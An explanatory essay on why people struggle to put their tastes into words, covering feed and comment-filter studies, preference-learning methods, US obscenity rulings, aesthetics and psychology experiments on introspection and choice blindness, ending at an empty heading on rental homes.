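# Putting tastes into words: why people find it hard, and whether examples can replace written instructions

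## Words, examples, ratings and demonstrations as ways to say what you like

People often know at once whether they like a post, a film or a paragraph, but have trouble saying why. This becomes a practical problem when a machine, such as a social media feed, a comment filter or a writing assistant, has to act on what they like. A person can convey a taste in roughly two ways, by describing it in words or by showing it through examples. A taste here is a stable tendency of a person or a group to like some items and dislike others, whether or not anyone can describe it.

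*Bonsai* (2025) studies a tool of the same name that builds a feed for the social network Bluesky from a written description. Fifteen people tried it. One participant, P8, had no difficulty asking for topics such as quantum computing research and European politics, but could not convey what kind of post they wanted removed. The posts weren't advertisements, P8 explained, "it was just, like, someone saying, hey, this is a tool". Asking Bonsai to remove advertisements would miss these posts, and asking it to remove posts about tools would probably also remove some of the machine-learning news P8 had asked for.

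Suppose P8 stops trying to describe these posts and marks thirty of them "remove". P8 doesn't have to define anything, but the marks don't record what was wrong with the posts, which could be the product, the chummy tone or the sort of account that writes them. The system has to infer that from what the thirty have in common, and it can get it wrong. P8 said that on Twitter, asking to see less of something had never led to seeing less of it. Even so, some participants wanted to give Bonsai examples of posts they liked or disliked instead of a description. P5 found their feeds "very challenging to describe and put words to".

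### What the person supplies and what a system does with it

A written specification is a description in ordinary language of what a system should show, remove or produce. A prompt to a language model is one. The alternatives are these:

- A label is a yes-or-no judgment on one item, such as "keep" or "remove".
- A rating is a graded judgment on one item, such as four stars.
- A comparison is a judgment that one of two items is better.
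- A demonstration is a sample of the wanted result or behaviour, which the person makes or chooses: three emails in one's own style, or a robot arm guided by hand.

Example-based feedback covers words, examples, ratings and demonstrations, though researchers classify them slightly differently. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting feedback, groups labels and ratings together as "evaluative". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds corrections, where the person changes something the system did.

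A written specification can work without any training. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) built a comment filter that sent GPT-4 the user's description, a standard instruction and ten comments at a time, and GPT-4 returned a verdict on each. Their label-based filter instead turned every comment into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, then fitted a classifier, a statistical model that estimates the probability that this user would remove a given comment. For the next round of labelling, it picked the comments with probabilities nearest 0.5, where one more label helps most. Ratings work in much the same way, except that the model predicts a number of stars. A developer can train a system to imitate demonstrations, or give them the top score and train a scoring model using those scores.

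Comparisons need one more step, because nobody has given any single item a score. The standard solution is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score u, and that the person picks the higher-scoring item more often the further apart the two scores are:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If story A has a score of 2 and story B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the person should prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, developers start with a set of choices and find the scores that make those choices most probable. To score items that nobody has compared yet, they modify a language model to output one number for a text, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, and adjust it until its numbers fit the choices. Christiano and colleagues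 trained systems on human comparisons in 2017, and the approach is now central to how companies train language models, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the score is a proxy, not an absolute measurement. Someone who loves both stories may therefore make the same comparisons as someone who can't stand either, while a label or a rating would tell them apart.

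*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) formalizes a demonstration as an implicit choice among everything the person could have done, whereas a comparison is a choice between two things. Demonstrations would therefore carry a great deal of information if people could always produce what they like, but they can't. Plenty of people with good taste in novels have never written one. In the teaching experiments of *Show or Tell?* (2020), showing was robust but unspecific, while language was more precise when it worked. Many of the people who taught by chat immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned late or never that triangles were worthless.

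### Measuring whether the system got it right

To test what a system has learned about a person's taste, researchers use held-out items, which the person has judged but the system was not given. Wang and colleagues asked each of their 37 participants to label 100 YouTube comments for this purpose. On average, participants wanted 35 of the 100 comments removed.

Suppose 35 of 100 comments are unwanted, and a filter removes 40 comments, including 28 of the unwanted ones. Its precision, the share of removed comments that should have been removed, is 28/40, or 0.70. Its recall, the share of unwanted comments that it removed, is 28/35, or 0.80. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. For example, a filter that removes all 100 comments has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.35. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), giving 0.75 for the first filter and 0.52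 for the one that removes everything. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that removes nothing still classifies 65 of the 100 comments correctly.

Many models give each item a score and leave someone to choose the cut-off. AUC measures how good the scores are without a cut-off. Pairing each of the 65 wanted comments with each of the 35 unwanted ones gives 2,275 pairs. If the wanted comment has the higher score in 1,820 of them, the AUC is 0.80. AUC is therefore the chance that the model scores a random preferred item above a random rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

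### Five reasons why a description can fail

An articulation gap is a difference between what people want and what their written description conveys. It can arise for any of several reasons. People may not know why they like something, or they may know but have no word for it. They may have the words but fail to foresee the cases that will come up. They may not form a preference until they see the item. Or the reader may misunderstand their words. The interviews in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) are meant to narrow this gap by asking users about points that their first description left unclear.

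The best-known evidence that people can be unaware of what causes their preferences comes from a study in a shop. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The right-most pair beat the left-most by almost four to one. People explained their choice by things like softness and colour. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when the interviewers suggested it. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, notes that other readings are possible. Position might make the right-hand pair look brighter, so that the shopper is right about the reason for the choice but wrong about the stockings. Or the shopper may hear "why?" as a request to justify the choice. On any of these readings, "soft and bright" is useless as a specification because it fits all four pairs.

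Examples of what people chose can also misrepresent their tastes. A model fitted to shoppers' choices among identical stockings, with shelf position among its inputs, would predict those choices fairly well, but it would have learned something that no shopper accepts as their taste. The stockings are an extreme case because there was nothing to prefer. In "choice blindness" experiments, the items do differ. The experimenter asks a person which of two faces is more attractive, then secretly presents the other one as their choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reviews earlier work in which, on most such trials, people missed the swap and explained why they had picked a face they had turned down.

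Lacking the words for a preference is a milder problem than not knowing its cause, because the person at least knows what they are reacting to. Smell is the usual example, since most people can name only about half of a set of everyday odours. Croijmans and Majid (2016), in *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, asked 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices to describe wines and coffees. Novices often used words such as "nice", which express liking without identifying what is liked. Experts more often named a source, such as vanilla. Training helped only modestly. Wine experts described wine more consistently than the others did, but coffee experts had no such advantage with coffee, and neither group was better at identifying everyday smells. Some of the difficulty depends on the language a person speaks. Speakers of Jahai, on the Malay Peninsula, have dedicated smell words and name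 odours as easily as colours. Both missing words and hidden causes produce tacit preferences, which show in a person's judgments but which the person cannot state.

Written criteria can also miss cases nobody thought of. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine developers who wrote criteria for a language model's output and then graded samples of it. Two of them required that every name the model extracted from a text be a proper noun, but after seeing real output, both wanted to require this of only most names. The study's term for this is criteria drift, a change in a person's standards that comes from judging more items. It also describes a catch-22 in which the developers needed criteria to grade the output but had to grade output to find their criteria.

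A capable reader can fill some of these gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left half of a list of requirements out of each prompt and checked whether language models met the omitted ones anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models did so almost always. The figure was 70.7% for formatting habits, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a weather warning in a travel plan. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the reasoning model among them did better than the smaller open one, so current models presumably fill in more. But they still fill in defaults that suit most people, which are of limited help with a taste peculiar to one person. Writing everything down doesn't solve the problem either, because the more requirements Yang and colleagues put in a prompt, the worse the models followed them.

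It is hard to say whether those two developers discovered what they had wanted all along or came to want something new. Some psychologists think measurement reveals a preference that already exists, while others think people construct it when asked, as *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* explains. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, take the second view. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation, and all of them needed help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples, and in 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. That fits the idea that people form preferences when they see the options, although someone who has just asked for pictures of necklines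 may also feel obliged to pick one. Similarly, in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), nine of 12 feed users wanted different content but couldn't say what, and one said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of".

Finally, a reader can misunderstand a writer who knows exactly what they mean. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, asked people to sort films they had seen by how "scary", "boring" or "overrated" each was relative to another film. Agreement was 0.96 for "scary", 0.79 for "boring" and 0.77 for "overrated". The two lower figures show less agreement than they seem to, because the measure counts ties as agreement and, by its formula, still gives 0.5 to two raters who order a pair of films in opposite ways. Two raters tossing coins would average about 0.75, so a stranger learns almost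 nothing from "overrated". Agreement on "funny" was 0.95, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to mean slapstick to some people and odd characters to others.

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, define the "softness" of a description as the diversity of valid readings it allows. For example, an essay could be "original" because it has new ideas, an unusual style or a strange structure. They add that people may notice such distinctions only once they see their words applied. This happened to the developers in *Who Validates the Validators?*, who all had a rule against hashtags in the list of names. One developer meant that "#Nike" should be left out, while another meant that it should be listed as "Nike". Both got the same automatic check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second developer.

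No single case is evidence for all five reasons. Judges ruling on obscenity, people filtering comments and engineers training robots each face only some of these difficulties, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, a better vocabulary doesn't help someone who hasn't yet formed a preference.

### Three meanings of "replace"

Whether examples can replace a description depends on what the replacement has to do. It might have to predict the person's judgments on held-out items as well as the description would, require no more effort from the person, or let the person check what the system has learned and correct it. Examples can easily meet one of these requirements but not another. The imaginary model of the stocking shoppers meets the first, but it would meet the third only if someone could see that it relied on shelf position.

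Participants in a study by Wang and colleagues found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive but ill-defined, and it took them less mental effort than writing. But labelling can be tedious, and a casual user may not put up with making a hundred decisions, even easy ones.

Words have a clear advantage when people want to check and correct a record of their taste. Most recommender systems store a person's taste as a long list of numbers that the person can't interpret. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, propose storing it as a short text that the person can read and edit. In their invented example, a viewer likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Kill Bill* and dislikes *The Hangover*. The system uses these and a few other ratings to write that the viewer likes films about prison and dislikes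 romantic comedies. The viewer deletes the statement about prison films and explains that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics but welcome more refined romantic comedies. The next list of recommendations includes *Roman Holiday*.

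## Obscenity law: recognising something without being able to define it

From 1957 to 1973, the justices of the US Supreme Court tried to write down what makes a book or film obscene. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), they held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, doesn't cover obscenity, so a bookseller could go to prison for selling an obscene book. Under the *Roth* test, a work was obscene if an average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that its dominant theme appealed to prurient interest. State laws explained this as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion. Community standards are a group's taste, and the justices needed to describe that taste well enough for police, juries and shopkeepers to apply it.

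Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, and showed *The Lovers*, a French film about a woman who leaves her family for a young archaeologist. Almost all of the state's objections concerned one love scene in the last reel. Ohio's courts convicted him and fined him $2,500. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the conviction, but no more than two of them agreed on any one opinion.

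In his one-paragraph opinion, Justice Potter Stewart thought that states could punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define it and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it", he wrote, and he concluded that this film was not hard-core pornography. He later lamented that the phrase might become his epitaph, according to *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a reference article on the case from Middle Tennessee State University.

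Other justices said more about the film. Arthur Goldberg wrote that the love scene was so brief that only a censor's warning would make an audience notice anything questionable. William Brennan mentioned good reviews and showings in about 100 cities. But these remarks were about one film, and the justices still could not agree on a general statement. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, asked who could define "hard-core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity". Stewart's ability to recognise it on sight also did not help anyone who saw it differently. John Harlan, for example, had watched the film too and would have let Ohio ban it. He admitted that the outcome depended on how a work "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges".

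### Verdicts without reasons

In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a New York City newsstand clerk who had sold two paperbacks, *Lust Pool* and *Shame Agent*, to a plainclothes patrolman who asked for them by name. The justices favoured different tests, which they listed in an unsigned opinion, but they agreed that the conviction could not stand under any of them. The opinion gives the books' titles without describing their contents.

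After that, the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying a personal test, thought the material was not obscene. Hugo Black and William Douglas believed that government could not ban anything for obscenity, so in 1967 a defendant needed only three of the other seven votes. *Keney v. New York* (1967), decided five weeks after *Redrup*, consists of one sentence reversing the judgment, a citation of *Redrup* and a note of Harlan's disagreement. A reader can't learn from it what work the case was about. By 1973 the Court had decided 31 cases this way.

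Brennan, who had written the *Roth* opinion, dissented in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, a case about two Atlanta cinemas that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1973. His dissent described the problems caused by the lack of a clear definition. Sellers could not know in advance what was legal. Black had complained that, after fourteen separate opinions in three cases of 1966, not even the most learned judge could know. Brennan feared that sellers would avoid the risk by dropping lawful books as well. The Supreme Court could reverse lower courts without explanation even when they had analysed a work conscientiously, and Brennan thought that their attempts to follow its lead had often ended in "hopeless confusion". The trial judge in the Atlanta case wrote that the films could fairly be considered obscene and also that they were "not obscene", and Brennan couldn't tell which standard the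 judge had used. The Supreme Court also declined to review many convictions, which left them in force without finally settling whether the works were obscene.

Brennan was arguing that states should stop banning obscene material for consenting adults, and he does not count the books that shops withdrew. The effect on publishers is therefore only a reasonable inference about how frightened people behave. There is better evidence for the strain on the courts, because the majority agreed with him about it even though they rejected his conclusion.

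### Back to a written test

That majority got its own written test the same day, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). The defendant had sent out a mass mailing to advertise illustrated sex books, and five of the brochures reached a restaurant whose manager opened the envelope with his mother. Five justices complained that *Redrup* had made the Court an "unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States". Under their test, a state may ban a work only if all of these hold:

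- An average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A shopkeeper can check a book against a list of sexual conduct, but someone still has to decide what is "patently offensive" and what counts as "serious". Much of that falls to the jury. The *Miller* test specifies whose taste counts but doesn't describe that taste. The majority thought the country too big and diverse for a single national standard. People in Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what Las Vegas tolerated, and different juries might reach different verdicts on the same material. At the defendant's trial, the evidence about California's standards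 came from a police officer who had surveyed the state.

Brennan called the differences from the previous test mostly "academic". He thought everyone would understand a rule that let states ban any depiction or description of human sexual organs. In the terms used for comment filters, this rule would have high recall but very low precision, because it would also ban a vast range of literary, scientific and artistic masterpieces. After 16 years of trying, he saw no other wording that would work. Stewart joined Brennan's dissent in *Miller*.

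### The argument that some qualities have no definition

Perhaps the justices were just bad at drafting. Philosophers writing about quite different subjects have made a case that, for some qualities, no drafting would be good enough. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People can recognise something reliably without being able to tell how they do it.
2. For some qualities, no list of plain features guarantees that a thing has the quality.
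3. A richer vocabulary or a longer list would not change this.
4. So no written definition of these qualities can take the place of looking.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others, though we usually can't say how.

The claims about features and lists come from Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Sibley separates plain features from aesthetic qualities. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see plain features, such as pale colours or curved lines, but it takes some sensitivity to notice that something is "graceful", "delicate" or "garish". By sensitivity he means an ability to notice things, not personal liking. His argument still matters for likes and dislikes, because people often explain them in these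 words.

Sibley argues that a list of a thing's other features can never be enough to show that it is delicate, as it can be for some other words. A shape is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, but being good at chess can only count towards it, and nobody could deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. A valid contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and they are enough unless something such as fraud or duress cancels them. But a vase may be pale, slim and gently curved and still look insipid rather than delicate, and a regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. However full the description, someone who hasn't seen the vase can always wonder whether it is delicate.

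Sibley also denies that the trouble is a shortage of words or "simply a question of extreme complexity". He says the list would fail even with a name or a sample for every shade and curve, because the same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

### How much of the argument survives

Sibley accepts that plain features can rule a word out. A painting that consists of one or two very pale bars on a pale fawn ground can't be garish, and one can know that without seeing it. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a reply to Sibley, agrees that descriptive features are never sufficient but finds his talk of "negative" conditions misleading. Exclusions are useful whatever they are called, and the list of sexual conduct in *Miller* rules things out in this way. Under it, a shop that sells only gardening manuals is safe, but one that sells novels with explicit love scenes still has to guess whether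 they are obscene.

A description can also be useful without being a definition. A typical cosy room has a fire and soft chairs, although a room can be cosy with neither. Sibley grants that slimness and pale colour are typical of delicate things, so someone told that a vase is slim and pale can make a fair guess that it is delicate. Such a guess might be good enough for choosing a vase, but it's a poor basis for a criminal conviction.

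The weakest premise is that a longer list would never help. The fact that one colour can improve one picture and spoil another shows only that the colour has no fixed value by itself. Take a crude model of "balanced", in which L and R are the visual weight of the left and right halves of a picture, and the picture is balanced when

|L − R| < 1

Adding a figure of weight 2 on the left balances the picture if L was 2 and R was 4, but unbalances it if both were 4. The same feature helps in one case and hurts in the other, even though the rule is definite and uses only plain features.

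A statistical model fitted to thousands of labelled pictures can contain a huge number of interactions like this one. If such a model agreed with good judges on every held-out picture, a score above its cut-off would, for practical purposes, be a sufficient condition for "balanced", even though no person could state that condition.

Sibley has an answer of sorts to this. He imagines a man with no sensitivity who works out rules by shrewd observation. The man would frequently say the right thing, Sibley writes, but he would be guessing, and a slight change in the object might ruin his calculations at any time. Sibley seems right that the man doesn't see what other people see, and the same is presumably true of the model. Sibley offers no evidence of how often the man would be wrong, but this can be measured with held-out items.

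Sibley does have a point about meaning. Someone could deny that a high-scoring picture was balanced without misunderstanding the word, so the model isn't a definition. This hardly matters for predicting people's judgments, but it matters a good deal in court. A bookseller with an accurate model of obscenity could check a novel before ordering it instead of waiting for five justices to rule, but neither the bookseller nor a judge could say why the novel had failed.

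Polanyi's premise is true of faces, but people can have very different reasons for not being able to tell what they know. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three types of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do without the person being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
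- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person picks it up by taking part in that society's life.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins describes relational knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that you need telling. Collins had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and much of what they struggled to pass on was relational knowledge. The three types of tacit knowledge (relational, somatic and collective) usually come mixed together, and they feel alike to a person who lacks them. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two, but that nobody can foresee how to do it for collective knowledge, though he adds that some genius may manage it tomorrow.

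Some of the justices' silence after *Redrup* was relational, meaning they chose not to explain their decisions. Brennan admitted that by reversing convictions without opinions they had "deliberately and effectively obscured" their reasons. They could have written a paragraph about each work, as Goldberg did about *The Lovers*. That wouldn't have defined obscenity, but it would have given lower courts something to reason from.

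Community standards look more like collective knowledge. In 1913 the judge Learned Hand suggested that "obscene" should mark the "present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame" that a community had reached, and he expected that point to move. A definition that fitted the standards of 1913 would have been wrong by 1964. Similarly, Collins observes that machines can do much of what a master baker does, but deciding how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on knowing the society that will eat it.

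### Why 31 verdicts gave so little guidance

Each *Redrup* reversal was in effect a label on the material in one case. These labels settled disputes. The newsstand clerk's conviction was overturned, and it made no difference to the clerk which test each justice had applied.

Anyone who wanted to learn from the verdicts was much worse off. All 31 were "not obscene", so there were no examples from the other side of the line. An order like the one in *Keney* didn't even identify the material, so readers couldn't tell what the Court had cleared. The justices also used different tests. Black and Douglas would have cleared any book, so nobody could learn anything about a particular book from their votes.

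Sibley's account of precedents helps to explain what the *Redrup* orders lacked. With a word like "intelligent", he says, we can take a clear case and name the features that make it one. We can then argue consistently from that case to the next, but only if we have understood the precedent. The *Redrup* orders gave no reasons. People who label comments for their own filter can manage without reasons, since they will be there to judge the next comment too. But a bookseller in Paducah, Kentucky, whose conviction the Court reversed along with the New York clerk's, could not practically ask the Court about each new magazine before selling it.

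## Posters, jam and rental homes: how well people can explain their own choices

A justice who voted to clear a magazine could have tried to explain why. Psychologists have studied what happens when people explain much smaller choices, such as which poster to take home, and how accurate their explanations are.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Two posters were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, knowing they wouldn't have to hand in their answers. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters,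 and the experimenter unexpectedly told each student she could take home a copy of her favorite. The students chose alone, and the posters were rolled up so that the experimenter couldn't see which one they had taken.

Of the 21 students who hadn't written reasons, 20 (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). About 25 days later, in most cases, another experimenter phoned them to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had written reasons were less satisfied. They averaged −0.26 on a standardised score where 0 is roughly the average for everyone, and the others averaged 0.26.

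### How writing reasons could change a choice

Wilson and colleagues think that some qualities are much easier to put into words than others, and that writing reasons gives the easy ones too much weight. The students' notes are consistent with this. They gave an average of about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, compared with 1.6 for and 1.2 against each painting. Students who hadn't written notes overwhelmingly preferred the paintings, even though the notes alone would suggest a preference for the humorous posters. Those who had written notes then rated the posters closely in line with what they had written, with a correlation of 0.93.

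A toy example shows how this could lead to regret. Suppose that a student's liking for a poster depends on two scores out of 10, one for atmosphere, which is hard to describe, and one for humour, which is easy:

liking = w₁ × atmosphere + w₂ × humour

The Monet scores 9 for atmosphere and 1 for humour, and the cat scores 3 and 8. The student usually gives atmosphere a weight of 0.8 and humour 0.2, so her liking is 7.4 for the Monet and 4.0 for the cat. Writing down her reasons brings the joke to mind and shifts the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, so the Monet drops to 3.4 and the cat rises to 6.5. She takes the cat home. A few weeks later she has stopped analysing posters and her usual weights have returned, so her liking for the cat on her wall is back to 4.0.

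Some of the evidence supports this explanation. When they chose, the students who had written reasons liked their poster as much as the others liked theirs, so the dissatisfaction must have come later. But the explanation also implies that only students who had switched to a humorous poster should regret their choice, and the data on this are poor. Only eight reason-writers took a humorous poster, and the six whom the experimenters reached were the least satisfied, at −0.45. But reason-writers who took a painting were also less satisfied than other students who took one, at −0.10 against 0.23, and it isn't clear why. Wilson and colleagues accept that the explanation needs a more direct test.

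The effect was concentrated among students who had taken few art courses. In that group, satisfaction averaged −0.54 for those who gave reasons and 0.21 for those who didn't. Among students who had taken more courses, the averages were −0.02 and 0.14. The groups were small, and the difference between them was not significant on the standard test. Still, it makes sense that people who know more about art would have reasons that better match what they like. An earlier study by Wilson's group found the same pattern for political attitudes.

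Wilson and colleagues think that explaining a choice distorts it only some of the time. There are only a few plausible reasons to like a can opener, for example, and they are probably the real ones. A wrong reason also leaves the choice unchanged if it supports what the person already feels. Someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will go on liking it, though a system told to look for those colours would have the wrong instructions. There is also evidence that people can focus on how they feel about something, without asking why, and not change their minds.

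### Jam, courses and the trouble with experts

Two earlier experiments had more participants but judged their choices against a worse standard. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts. In the other experiment, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with "expert opinion", which here meant other students' course evaluations.

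Some students in the course experiment had to evaluate every attribute of every course instead of analysing their reasons. Their choices also moved away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that judging many attributes makes the options look more alike. This should worry anyone who plans to use written criteria, because scoring an item on a list of stated qualities is much the same exercise.

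Agreement with experts is an odd test of taste, however. Wilson and colleagues later made this objection themselves, asking what harm there is in preferring a different brand of jam from the experts. In the poster experiment, they instead used the student's own opinion a few weeks later as the standard. That makes it the most relevant of the three experiments to taste, though it is also the smallest.

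### Describing a face and then recognising it

Psychologists have tested a related effect far more thoroughly. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Participants who then wrote a description of the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who had listed US states and their capitals. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. A later meta-analysis put the effect at about 12%, and even that may be too high, because the literature contained more statistically significant results than such small studies should have produced.

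Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, following a plan they had all committed to before collecting data. Each laboratory aimed for at least 50 people per group and used the original video and line-up. Because of a mistake in the plan, participants described the robber straight after the video and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before they saw the line-up. Describing him made them only 4% less likely to identify him. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the results, and 22 laboratories ran the experiment again with the crossword first and the description just before the line-up. This time, describing the robber made people 16% less likely to identify him. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, called the results "unequivocal support" for verbal overshadowing.

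The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original figure and highly sensitive to timing. The replication makes it more believable that describing a picture can interfere with a judgment about it. It doesn't replicate the poster experiment, though, because it tested memory, and a line-up has a right answer, which a choice between posters doesn't. A person who writes a description of the feed they want and then immediately labels posts might also label them differently from someone who waits a day. That's only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

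### Reasons for choices that people never made

In the 1977 paper that reported the stockings experiment, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have "little or no introspective access" to their higher mental processes. On this view, shoppers know they like a pair of stockings, but they work out why roughly as a stranger would, from general ideas about what makes stockings good. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson had conceded by 2002 that these claims went too far.

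The stocking experiment also can't show which shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Some of them would have taken the right-hand pair wherever it was, so position explains the pattern in the group but not any particular person's choice. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing the research in Nisbett and Wilson's paper. They had designed the choice-blindness experiment partly to fill this gap. In it, an experimenter hands someone the face they rejected, so any reason that fits only that face must be false.

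In the original version, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and used a card trick to swap three of each person's choices for the faces they had rejected (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*). Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned only in the interview afterwards. The reasons they gave for the swapped choices were as long, detailed and confident as those they gave for their real choices.

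Some of these reasons could only be about the wrong face, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others could only be about the face they had originally chosen. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. So even people who don't mention a swap sometimes give a true reason.

Johansson told the BPS Digest, published by the British Psychological Society, that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly, with two experiments run on a computer instead of with card tricks. In one, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the other, 23 chose between faces. The researchers swapped eight choices in each and measured the size of people's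 pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, they told participants that some choices had been swapped and asked them to pick out which ones.

Pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even on trials where participants said nothing. In the experiment with photographs, people picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought it was part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence for unreported noticing conclusive, which seems fair for the photographs. The evidence is weaker for faces, where people picked out only 20 of 68 unmentioned swaps. A widened pupil also doesn't prove that someone knew what had happened.

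It hardly matters who is right if the aim is to collect people's reasons. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, eight said that they had gone along with it and given reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen. If they knew about the swap, their preference hadn't changed, but the reasons they gave still didn't reflect it.

### Can a chatbot trainer trust the reasons attached to labels?

When companies collect comparisons to train a chatbot, they may also want a sentence explaining each choice, because this seems to provide both an example and a description. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how useful such explanations are. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them why.

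People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Wu used language models to trace each explanation to one of the two answers, and checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation fitted | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person said the answer was not the one they chose | 18 | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
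| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an answer about the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The vague explanations included "Good response. I like it", which is no more useful to a system than the label alone.

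Wu concludes that the preferences behind chatbot training are unstable. The swaps are weak evidence for that, because each person had chosen before the page changed, and an ordinary labelling tool would have recorded the right choice. Among the explanations that fitted one of the answers, 62% fitted the answer the person had actually chosen. The task may also have encouraged participants to invent reasons, because they had to write a minimum amount and could no longer see the two answers side by side, whereas professional labellers often can.

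The implication for ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps anything, is more worrying. The answer on the screen is always the one the person chose, so an invented reason fits it as well as a true one, and reading the explanation next to the answer can't show which it is. A better check is to use the reason to predict the person's other choices. If someone says they chose an answer for its list of steps, they should also tend to choose answers with steps among the held-out items. If they don't, the developer should trust their labels over their explanation.

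Labels can be unreliable as well. In *Position*, a paper on the feedback that companies use to train chatbots, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels record no preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people were asked the same political question months apart and often seemed to answer at random. Other labels record a preference that the person formed on the spot, and that would have been different if the question had been worded another way. Asking again is an obvious check, but an answer can also change because a person's standards shift as they label. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judging harm is harder than picking a favourite poster, so labels of taste may be more reliable than that figure suggests.

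### Rental homes: when people get a list of attributes

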